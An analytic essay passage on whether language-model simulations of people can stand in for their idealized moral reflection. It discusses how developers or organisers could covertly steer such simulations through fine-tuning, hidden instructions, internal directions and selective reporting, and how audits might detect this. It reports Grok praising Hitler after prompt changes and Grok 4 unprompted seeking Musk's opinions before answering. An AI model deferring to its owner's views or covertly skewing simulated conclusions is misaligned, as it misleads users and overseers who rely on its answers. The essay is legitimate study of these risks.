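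Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Defenders could also require the advisor to have only as much information as the person could take in. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate her. This reply works well for someone who wishes she were more sensitive to her friends, but not for someone who is proud of her bluntness.

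### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his description of it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal also includes the condition that people had grown up together for longer, and the AI would rely on their wishes only where these converge.

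Yudkowsky meant this as a way for an AI to find out what people value, so it can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. Most ideal-advisor theories instead try to define value, and a definition has to be right in every case. For a single person, the AI would model how she makes decisions, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and see what she would then choose. In the bleach example, she would leave the bleach alone. The method depends on separating her beliefs from her values, and Yudkowsky admits that an accurate model of anyone's decisions would be very messy.

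Becoming "more the people we wished we were" depends on a person's own ideals as well as better information. Relying on her own ideals helps with Rosati's first objection, but they can conflict with her other desires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but Carlsmith points out that both are desires, and asks why a desire about desires should take priority.

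### A cook who thinks fish feel nothing

Suppose Ruth runs a fish restaurant and a builder has made a simulation of her. She is sure that fish feel no pain, so she lets them suffocate on ice. She loves her dog and thinks it is wrong to hurt an animal for pleasure. On Sundays she goes fishing, as she used to with her father. If someone asks whether there is anything wrong with how her fish die, she says no, and a faithful simulation of her says the same.

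The builder first corrects the simulated Ruth's factual beliefs. Trout have nerve endings that respond to injury, and injured trout behave more normally after painkillers. The simulated Ruth now answers that the fish should die quickly. Most people would probably still call this Ruth's verdict, because it follows from what she already thinks about pain.

Even this step can be disputed. Biologists disagree about whether fish consciously feel pain, so the builder has to replace Ruth's certainty with a probability, and a simulation that starts from 20% may answer differently from one that starts from 90%. Ruth also sells fish, which may be why she believes they feel nothing. If so, the real Ruth would probably find another excuse when shown the evidence, and a simulation that calmly accepts the evidence has a better character than hers as well as better information.

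Next the builder deals with inconsistencies. The simulated Ruth now holds three views that can't all be true: hurting animals for pleasure is wrong, angling hurts animals for pleasure, and there is nothing wrong with angling. She has to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. She could conclude that angling is wrong and stop. She could also decide that the rule protects only animals that people live with, or that an afternoon by the river with her father's rod is more than pleasure.

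If Ruth hates contradicting herself, she may accept as her own view whichever of these she would have chosen. A critic could answer that choosing between them is the moral decision, and that the builder has let the language model make it for her. Carlsmith asks why a person should give up her other values for consistency when it is only one of the things she cares about.

The builder changes the simulation's emotional responses last. Ruth feels almost nothing for fish, which don't scream, so the builder makes the simulation respond to a suffocating cod as Ruth would to a suffocating dog. The simulated Ruth then closes the restaurant and starts campaigning against the fishing industry.

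People will probably disagree sharply about this. A defender might call Ruth's indifference a kind of blindness that she would be glad to lose. On Rosati's view, Ruth may see no reason to listen to the campaigner, because the campaigner has sympathies that Ruth lacks. The builder could also have made the simulated Ruth calmer about every animal, including the dog, and Carlsmith argues that the facts alone don't favour vivid sympathy over cool detachment. Ruth's own ideals seem the best guide here. The campaigner has some claim to speak for her if she wishes she felt more for animals, but very little if she thinks people are already too sentimental.

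### When the order matters

The builder could have made these changes in another order. If the simulated Ruth already grieves for fish when she notices the contradiction, she will probably give up angling. If she first resolves the contradiction by limiting the rule to pets, she may treat her later grief as a mistake.

Lukas Gloor lists such ordering effects in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* and mentions a model in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they get their views to fit together.

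Suppose Ruth starts undecided and hears three arguments: that pain matters equally in any animal (strength 6), that people owe more to their pets (strength 6), and that nobody should risk causing pain when avoiding it is easy (strength 9). She accepts an argument if it is stronger than her attachment to her present view. Her attachment to a new view is the strength of its argument plus 2, and it grows by another 2 whenever she rejects a rival.

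If the argument about equal pain comes first, her attachment to it is 8. The argument about pets, which has a strength of 6, then fails and raises her attachment from 8 to 10. The argument for caution, which has a strength of 9, fails too, although it would have succeeded if it had come second.

| Order in which she hears the arguments | Final view |
|---|---|
| Equal pain, pets, caution | Equal pain |
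| Equal pain, caution, pets | Caution |
| Pets, equal pain, caution | Pets |
| Pets, caution, equal pain | Caution |
| Caution, equal pain, pets | Caution |
| Caution, pets, equal pain | Caution |

Ruth has heard all three arguments in every row, so the differences don't come from missing information. She favors caution in four of the six orders, but calling that "what Ruth would conclude" assumes either that the six orders are equally likely or that the most common result is the one that counts. Without her growing attachment to the view she has already defended, she would favor caution every time. But removing that attachment is another idealization, and a doubtful one, because the attachment is partly a bias and partly what it means to have convictions.

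Sometimes there is no stable answer. Bykvist's *Well-being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Asking her future self for advice won't help, because whichever choice she makes, her future self will recommend the other.

The different endpoints may still overlap. Equal pain and caution both count against letting fish suffocate, so five of the six orders lead Ruth to reject how she kills them now. Carlsmith similarly expects nearly all of a person's idealized versions to reject some things, such as torturing cats, but to disagree about much else. A simulation could report these points of agreement without giving a single answer to the rest.

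### Leaving values open

Carlsmith argues more broadly that nothing determines a single correct way to idealize a person. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrored machines. This version can't explain why, and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He might be wiser than Carlsmith, or something in the idealization might have turned him into a stranger.

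Carlsmith can't choose between idealized versions of himself from the facts alone, since two people who know everything may still want different things. His present preferences about how to idealize himself may conflict or be mistaken. He can't rely on his idealized preferences either, because he would first need to know which idealization to consult. Almost any process could also produce a person who approves of it, even by brainwashing them.

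One reply is to hope that all reasonable procedures reach roughly the same conclusions. Another is to accept some vagueness, as people do with most concepts. Carlsmith takes both seriously, but concludes that idealized versions of a person are better seen as advisors the person can follow or ignore. At some point people have to decide what to value, and can't just discover it.

Gloor largely agrees and describes the decisions involved more concretely. His reflection procedures consist of an environment, which provides the means for thinking, and a strategy for using it. In his favourite environment, someone lives in comfortable surroundings with a very capable AI advisor and can run experiments on copies of themselves, for example to see how their values might differ if they had read the same philosophers in another order.

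Designing an environment for reflection already involves moral choices. A person who reflects alone may become lonely, but companions will influence them. If the outside world is paused, nobody in it needs help urgently, and the person may come to care less about preventing suffering than about planning a wonderful future.

Strategies range from conservative ones, which protect some existing convictions, to open-minded ones, which delay forming any. Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people. People have a good reason to wait if they expect to understand the options much better later. But they may reasonably protect a conviction if they already understand the alternatives clearly, especially if they doubt they could resist unwanted changes during the reflection.

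A commenter asked how it could be safe to form convictions while we are still so confused about matters such as consciousness. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people can have convictions and still be open to good reasons against them.

Some people's values may also be what Gloor calls under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about the person would not determine a single set of values. He sees nothing wrong with this if the person understands it and is content to leave the question open. A simulation should be able to leave it open too. If Ruth has no settled view about wild fish, "undecided" may be the correct report even after long reflection. A language model can still produce a definite answer, and probably will if its builder rewards clear conclusions.

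### Idealization that nobody chose

Language models already tend to make the people they imitate too knowledgeable, too consistent and too ready to give the respectable answer. A model trained on the research on fish pain may not reliably answer as someone who hasn't read it would, so even the supposedly faithful simulation of Ruth may already include part of the builder's first correction.

Some of these changes resemble what the philosophers had in mind, but nobody chose them for Ruth. A more typical answer is also not necessarily better founded. Gloor points out that by the late eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham was already arguing for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. A model trained only on the writing of Bentham's time might have shifted a simulation of him away from these views.

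Improvements are also hard to tell from errors. In a survey test, any difference from the real person's answer counts as an error, but an improved simulation is supposed to differ. If the simulated Ruth gives up angling, she may have reached the conclusion that the real Ruth would reach after years of thought, or she may have drifted to the model's usual opinion about animals. Researchers can't settle this by comparing her with the real Ruth, who hasn't done those years of thinking.

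The builder can partly check the first correction by giving the real Ruth the same evidence about trout and seeing how she responds. The more ambitious changes are much harder to check. Even if Ruth accepts the campaigner's conclusion after talking to her, this doesn't show that Ruth would have reached it herself, because a persuasive enough simulation could have talked her into it.

### Three ways to handle improvements

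The builder could run a faithful simulation alongside several improved ones and report all the results. For Ruth, one run would correct only the facts, a second would also remove the contradictions, and a third would add the emotional changes. Readers could see which change turned her against fishing. The builder could also present the arguments to each version in many different orders, which would cost far more with real people. But reporting the runs separately doesn't determine which one to follow, and the comparison means little unless the faithful run matches Ruth.

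Ruth could instead approve the improvements beforehand. She might let the builder correct her factual errors and point out contradictions, but forbid making her more sentimental. This respects her ideals, but it gives her present preferences about improvement an authority that her other preferences don't have. She may be torn about them or fail to foresee their consequences. A person could even approve a procedure that protects false beliefs from all future evidence. Trying the changes on a few familiar questions first would give Ruth a better idea of what she was approving, although whoever chose the options would still have some influence over her.

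The third possibility is for Ruth to accept or reject each step of the reflection as it happens. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, offers some support for this. He imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion. The conversion was reasonable, but the evidence didn't require it, and the actual person has no good reason to convert. Shemmer argues that an advisor should recommend only what the person could in principle reasonably accept, even if only by relying on the judgment of someone she has good reason to trust.

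Shemmer concludes that what the advisor can reasonably want for a person depends on what the advisor could reliably convey to her. He sees this as a difficulty for Railton, because the resulting advice may fall short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. The limit seems reasonable for simulations, since it requires the simulated Ruth to give reasons that the real Ruth can examine.

Checking every step would be slow, and Ruth might accept each one yet end up with views she would have rejected at the start. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist could agree with every page of it. If Ruth were shown the likely outcome before she started, she could decline, but she would then be refusing to read an argument because it might convince her.

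For Ruth, the builder could combine these methods by correcting her factual errors in a separately reported run, showing her the contradictions, and changing her emotional responses only if she asks. If the original person has died, the builder can only report the runs separately, unless the person left instructions about which improvements to allow.

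## Could whoever controls the model steer the conclusions?

Ruth can refuse an improvement only if her builder tells her about it. Somebody could also push her simulation towards a conclusion without telling her, or without realizing they were doing it. People would have strong reasons to influence a reflection that will guide irreversible decisions, and one model might be simulating thousands of people at once.

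### Six points of influence

The table follows a simulated reflection from model training to the final report. The organiser is whoever runs the reflection, and may also be the builder.

| Point of influence | Who holds it | How visible its use would be |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the underlying model | The developer, including the people who rate its answers | Outsiders see only the resulting answers |
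| Later fine-tuning | The developer or the builder | Hidden unless they publish the data and the weights |
| Hidden instructions | The developer, the company running the service, or the builder | Obvious if published, otherwise visible only through changed answers |
| Personal record | The builder, and the original if still alive | The original can spot false entries but may miss omissions |
| Choice and order of arguments | The organiser, and often the model itself | The transcript shows the arguments used but not those left out |
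| Choice of runs to report | The organiser | Invisible unless someone else knows how many runs there were |

Developers can't avoid making moral choices during training. After a model has learned to predict text, people rate its answers using the developer's rules, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that whoever writes these rules must decide which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. Companies disclose only part of this process, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a particular answer.

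### What training and fine-tuning can shift

Most models have similar political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that its true average might be zero.

These leanings also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When one added sentence identified the person asking as a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%. A matching sentence about a progressive Democrat had much less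 effect, perhaps because the models were already answering as if to an academic who expected liberal answers. A harmless note in the prompt, such as "this reflection is for a university ethics centre", might therefore affect a simulation's conclusions, though nobody has tested this.

Developers can also change a model's values on purpose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers trained a model's preferences towards those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. The same method could be used to train a model towards someone else's preferences.

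Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's opinions on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Putting some of the same examples in the prompt had a weaker effect in the same direction. Even fine-tuning on answers written to be balanced moved the model to the right.

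Other shifts are harder to explain. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support certain teams changed its political answers, for no clear reason. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found changes in political scores after fine-tuning for ordinary tasks such as summarising. Harmful training data can also pass a company's screening.

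A builder who fine-tunes a model on Clara's essays about tax might also change her simulation's views on prisons. The new views would often be a reasonable guess, since opinions on the two topics tend to go together. But the guess would be wrong if Clara holds an unusual combination of views, and the builder might never notice. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) traced this kind of spread to units inside the model that affect its stance on many topics. Restraining those units during fine-tuning reduced the spread by only 20% on average.

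### Directions inside the model

While a language model writes, each stage of its calculation produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers recorded these numbers while three open models played up to 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. Adding a little of the main direction as a model wrote changed how fully it took on a role. Larger amounts often made its style mystical or theatrical.

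Whoever runs the model could make such an adjustment without leaving a trace in the prompt or the personal record. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. In the default assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but it responds strongly to phishing when the model plays an evil character. This is partly encouraging, because it suggests that playing a character changes more than the wording. But if one direction encodes the preferences of every character, a single adjustment might shift all the simulated people together, though nobody has tried this on simulations of real individuals.

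### How instructions changed Grok's answers in 2025

Instructions are the quickest way to change a model's behaviour. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt during 2025 are the best-documented example of their effects.

In February, an instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, another employee added, without permission, a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began to mention the subject unprompted, according to PolitiFact. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI then promised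 tighter controls and said it would publish its system prompts.

The July changes were company policy. In the new prompt, quoted in Fortune (2025), xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok had praised Hitler, which presumably nobody at xAI intended. The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

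The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. In an example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok was asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) also quotes the finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

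The reporters recreated older behaviour by restoring older instructions, so the instructions probably caused the shifts. Their effect was fast and generally imprecise, but sometimes precise enough to change a particular answer. WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station, reports that after Musk promised a fix by morning, Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility rates.

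Grok was not imitating anyone in these cases. The closest evidence about simulated people comes from *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), which gave a political questionnaire to seven open models playing up to 200,000 invented people. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to the descriptions moved the answers in the intended direction in every model. A left-wing libertarian label worked on all the largest models but sometimes backfired on small ones. The descriptions were short, and a simulation based on a detailed record of a real person might be harder to shift this way.

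### The record, the arguments and the runs

A builder can influence a simulation without writing anything false. Bernardelle and colleagues found that the themes of a description were linked to political shifts even when the description had no political label. For Ruth, a builder could include every story about her dog and leave out the Sundays by the river with her father, and she would probably take longer to notice that omission than an invented story.

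The organiser also decides which arguments the simulation hears, and in what order. In the example with the three arguments about fish, an organiser could get any of the three conclusions by choosing the order. The wording matters too. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Extra training on persuasive arguments made one model's texts change readers' opinions 73% more, while texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. Training can therefore make a model's arguments more persuasive, whether or not their conclusions are right. Simulations may respond to different features of an argument than these readers did. But if one model writes the arguments and also plays the people who judge them, whoever controls it can influence both the arguments and the judgements.

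Selective reporting may be the easiest way to steer the conclusions. If a simulated reflection has a 20% chance of reaching the conclusion the organiser wants, the chance of getting it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The organiser can then publish only that run, with a genuine transcript. An honest organiser could unintentionally bias the results by discarding runs that seem to have gone wrong, if those tend to be the ones with uncomfortable conclusions.

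Summaries can also hide disagreement. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that combining repeated answers by majority vote left minority opinions almost unrepresented. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could pass off simulated opinions as real ones.

### Deliberate steering and accidental bias

The answers alone often don't show whether anyone intended a bias. The simulations in the Columbia study judged hiring by algorithm more mildly than people did, and also found targeted online advertising less intrusive. These answers would suit a technology company, but Peng and colleagues suggest the bias could have arisen unintentionally, for example from the text the model learned from or the ratings people gave its answers.

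The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its published instructions didn't tell it to. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. If this explanation is right, Grok deferred to its owner without anyone having told it to. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

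Whether a bias is accidental or deliberate matters when choosing safeguards. An accidental bias doesn't change in response to a test, but someone steering the model on purpose can run the test privately and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### A thousand simulations on one model

Both kinds of bias are more serious when every simulation runs on the same model, because averaging across even a thousand simulations removes only the mistakes that differ between them.

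Suppose each simulation's error, meaning the gap between its conclusion and its original's, has two independent parts. The model adds one part to everybody, and the other is particular to that simulation. Let σ² be the variance of the whole error, a measure of its typical size, and let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from the common part. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two simulations' errors. Averaging N simulations divides the variance of the individual part by N but leaves the common part as it was, so the variance of the average is

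σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With n fully independent errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent simulations the N correlated ones are worth:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 10 simulations | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the simulations have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a thousand of them provide only as much evidence as between three and four independent ones, and so would a million. The correlation could come from a leaning the model acquired in training, a hidden instruction, or a hidden anchor of the kind that may explain some simulated debates.

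Nobody has measured ρ for simulated moral reflection, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But surveys show a similar limit. In the Columbia study, the simulations' average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking ten people at random, even though each of the nineteen studies had about 700 participants, all with their own simulations. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated how many real people each of eight models could stand in for. The best, GPT-4o, could stand in for about 58 on opinion questions, and no model could stand in for many more than 20 on school mathematics. Newer models might do better, but running any model more often would reduce only the random noise.

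### What the operators of emulations could control

The operators of brain emulations would have a lot of power too. They would own the hardware, design the surroundings, and decide which books and visitors the emulated people could see. They could rewind a copy after an unwelcome argument and try again, or report only the copies that agreed with them. They could also run a thousand copies of one obliging person, and the copies' errors would be closely correlated.

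But a thousand emulated people would start with opinions learned from different families, teachers and quarrels, not from the operators, and no system prompt could change them all at once. Their errors would still correlate somewhat, because people of one period share moral blind spots. Flaws in the scanning method could also cause shared errors. An operator might learn to edit emulated brains directly, though this would require understanding how a brain stores opinions, which is not needed to copy one.

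### What safeguards would miss

Running the same reflection on several companies' models could expose an instruction or a round of fine-tuning that only one company had used. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) found that some of its simulation results held across three companies' models, while another depended on which model was used. An organiser could treat results that depend on the model as unreliable.

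This check would miss any bias that the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Moral questions have no answer key, but models' positions can still be compared. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on proposals from the Swedish election. The models' average correlations with one another ranged from 0.63 for Grok to 0.82 for Claude and Gemini. Models simulating the ChangeMyView posters had also agreed more with each other than with the posters.

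*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because all the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. Still, if five models' leanings correlated at even 0.6, the five would be equivalent to about one and a half independent models. The models may also be learning from one another. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, about 356,000 times by March 2026.

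Open weights would let outsiders run the same model and look for suspicious internal directions. Bernardelle and colleagues collected over 260 million answers from open models, far more than a reader of published transcripts could check. But outsiders couldn't tell from the weights why a model leans as it does, and publishing the weights doesn't prove that the organiser used them in the reported runs.

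Publishing the prompts would expose crude instructions like those of February and May 2025, but it would not have revealed Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. When xAI published the July prompts, Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a politically incorrect chatbot* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the company had made other, unpublished changes. Publishing the personal records would help others find omissions, but many people would refuse to make their diaries public, so a trusted inspector could read them instead.

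The best check on selective reporting is for outsiders to rerun the simulations, which is easier if the organiser publishes the code and the output of every run, as Jang and colleagues did. But if the model is biased, rerunning the simulations on it will repeat the bias. Reruns also become impossible once a company withdraws a model whose weights it never released.

Outsiders can also watch for changes in a model they can't inspect. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked models the same questions before and after altering the system prompt, converted the answers into lists of numbers, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. When they added religious instructions to GPT-4o-mini, the test caught 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged cases. But the test needs answers from before the steering began, so it can't detect a bias that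 was there from the start. It can also react to changes as trivial as a typing error, and the researchers tried it only on changes to system prompts.

An audit that looks only at averages can miss a change. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives, although its average position had stayed the same. An auditor of simulated reflection would therefore need to test many different simulated people.

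Organisers can limit their own freedom to steer the conclusions by registering the arguments, their order, the number of runs and the rule for reporting them in advance, as Peng and colleagues did with their outcomes before collecting any answers. They could also randomise the order. Registration would stop them from adjusting the procedure after seeing the results, but it would not correct a slanted list of arguments, so people who expect to disagree with the organisers should help to write the list. Registration would also cover only the opening of a long reflection, because the model would write most of the later arguments itself.

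## Would a simulation's conclusion carry the person's authority?

Suppose nobody has steered Clara's simulation, and after a long reflection it concludes that using up the good soil and leaving people in 300 years much worse off would be wrong. Clara thinks it would be permissible. She could take the conclusion as evidence of what she would think after the same reflection. But that wouldn't entitle other people to treat it as her decision, just as knowing for certain how she will vote doesn't entitle a pollster to fill in her ballot.

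The strength of the evidence depends on how often the simulation would reach this conclusion even if the person would not. Say Clara thinks there is a 30% chance that centuries of thought would turn her against using up the soil. If her simulation reaches that view in 80% of the cases where she would, and in 40% of the cases where she wouldn't, its conclusion should raise her estimate to 46%. If the underlying model pushes simulations towards that view so strongly that hers reaches it 80% of the time in both cases, her estimate should stay at 30%.

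Even strong evidence about Clara's later opinion gives her only a limited reason to adopt it now, since three centuries of thought can end in a mistake. If the simulation offers a convincing argument, she can accept it on its merits, as she could if she had read it in an anonymous pamphlet, and it hardly matters whose simulation produced it.

### A predictor for patients who cannot decide

Bioethicists already argue about whether a prediction can substitute for a decision. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

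*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. For such cases, the paper proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, health records or questionnaire answers. Relatives and doctors could then ask this predictor, in effect a simulation of the patient, what she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide.

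An earlier proposal relied on surveys of demographically similar people to predict a patient's preferences. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares that approach to sentencing an offender by the reoffending rate of his demographic group. Fine-tuning a model on the patient's own words is meant to meet this objection, so that the prediction reflects her reasons.

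In the closest tests, such predictors were about 70% accurate, roughly the same as relatives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report 70.6% accuracy for a prototype that used a different kind of machine learning. The group that built it included two critics of their proposal. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 was 70.5% accurate when given examples of a patient's other choices. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

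A test on a moral question went worse. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but these examples hardly improved their predictions of the person's other decisions. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

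Earp and colleagues are encouraged by the 85% reported for the 2024 Stanford simulations, and suggest that a predictor that good would beat most relatives. But the 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when retested, while the figures for relatives are raw accuracy, so the comparison makes the simulations look better against relatives than they are.

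Sharadin also points out that there are many reasonable ways to build a predictor, and that the resulting predictors will disagree about the same patient. If two simulations of Clara are built from the same diaries with different models, and one opposes using up the soil while the other approves, the diaries don't determine which conclusion carries her authority.

### The autonomy objection

Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving patients the right treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. In his example, a doctor who secretly gives a placebo to a patient capable of deciding for himself fails to respect the patient's autonomy, even if the placebo matches the patient's presumed values. Annoni thinks preference predictors may still be worth having, because they could honour a patient's identity and take some of the burden off relatives.

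In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that the current choices of people who can decide have "clear priority", and that values inferred from a record matter only when the person can't choose and has left no instructions that cover the case. They add that if autonomy always required explicit consent at the time, acting on advance directives and giving unconscious patients emergency treatment would violate it too.

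This is a good defence of letting a predictor inform decisions about an unconscious patient, but it counts against giving simulations authority over living people. Clara is awake and can decide, so by the same reasoning she has the last word if she and her simulation disagree about the soil.

Clara, unlike the patient, can still decide what to do with a report of how her reflection might have gone. A defender could answer that she is incapacitated in one respect, since she can't think for 300 years and nobody can ask her what she concluded. But a hospital may have to act right away, whereas a long reflection is supposed to keep decisions open until people are ready to make them. The comparison would be closer if the decision couldn't wait or if Clara had died.

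People also mean different things by autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes sovereignty (making the decision oneself) from authenticity (the decision fitting one's preferences). An accurate enough simulation might give Clara authenticity, but even a perfectly accurate one can't give her sovereignty unless she adopts the conclusion herself.

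Other critics object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues call this a double standard, because most people would accept a relative's report of what the patient wanted even if the relative didn't know why. Their reply seems right, but the relative is passing on something the patient said. Clara has never said what she thinks after three centuries of reflection, so her simulation has no such statement to pass on.

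A predictor could also cite its evidence, for example an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could check the email and weigh it against everything else they know about him. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that nobody needs the predictor when the record holds relevant evidence like this. The record never contains the conclusion of a long reflection, so the simulation can't be unnecessary for this reason, but its evidence gets weaker with each step away from anything the original person said.

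In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should reflect the patient's deeper values rather than the choice she would actually make. Most people would agree that if a woman always refused injections out of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold an intravenous drug from her once she is unconscious. But somebody has to judge which of her refusals express her values, so the result is partly an interpretation of her, as with the improvements to Ruth's simulation.

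An accurate predictor might gain authority in practice even if nobody grants it any. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that relatives and doctors might become morally or legally obliged to follow its predictions. Earp and colleagues want people to stay responsible for decisions and treat the output as information. One of their reviewers worried that even a voluntary tool would pressure families, and they agree this is a risk. A simulation with Clara's name, voice and confidence could put similar pressure on Clara.

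### Representing people in a group

Decisions about the far future would be collective, so a simulation might act as Clara's representative in an assembly. Jarrett and colleagues give a mathematical definition of a good representative. They don't require it to say what the person would say, because style and wording may not affect the decision. They also think matching each remark is not enough, because small errors can build up as a discussion goes on. Their test is whether the group ends up with equally good outcomes. In simplified form,

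gap = max |E(score with the real people) − E(score with their representatives)|,

where E is the expected value and the score is how much a participant approves of the outcome. The maximum is the largest difference across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of scoring. A gap of 0 means perfect representation.

This is a sensible target for testing procedures, but it can be too easy to meet. In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, replacing one person's criticisms with a simulation's changed the group's final statement less than replacing everybody's did. They suspect that the procedure ignored unusual criticisms. If nothing Clara says can change a procedure's outcome, nearly any simulation would represent her perfectly in it. Taking the maximum over several procedures helps only if dissent can change the outcome of at least one of them.

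People also want much more from a representative than equal outcomes. Voters can choose a member of parliament, demand an explanation and vote for someone else next time. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the best evidence for a representative is endorsement by the people it represents, but in their experiment they used another model to estimate that endorsement. Clara could endorse her simulation's contributions one by one, but she would then be taking part herself, with the simulation drafting for her.

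### What the original agrees to

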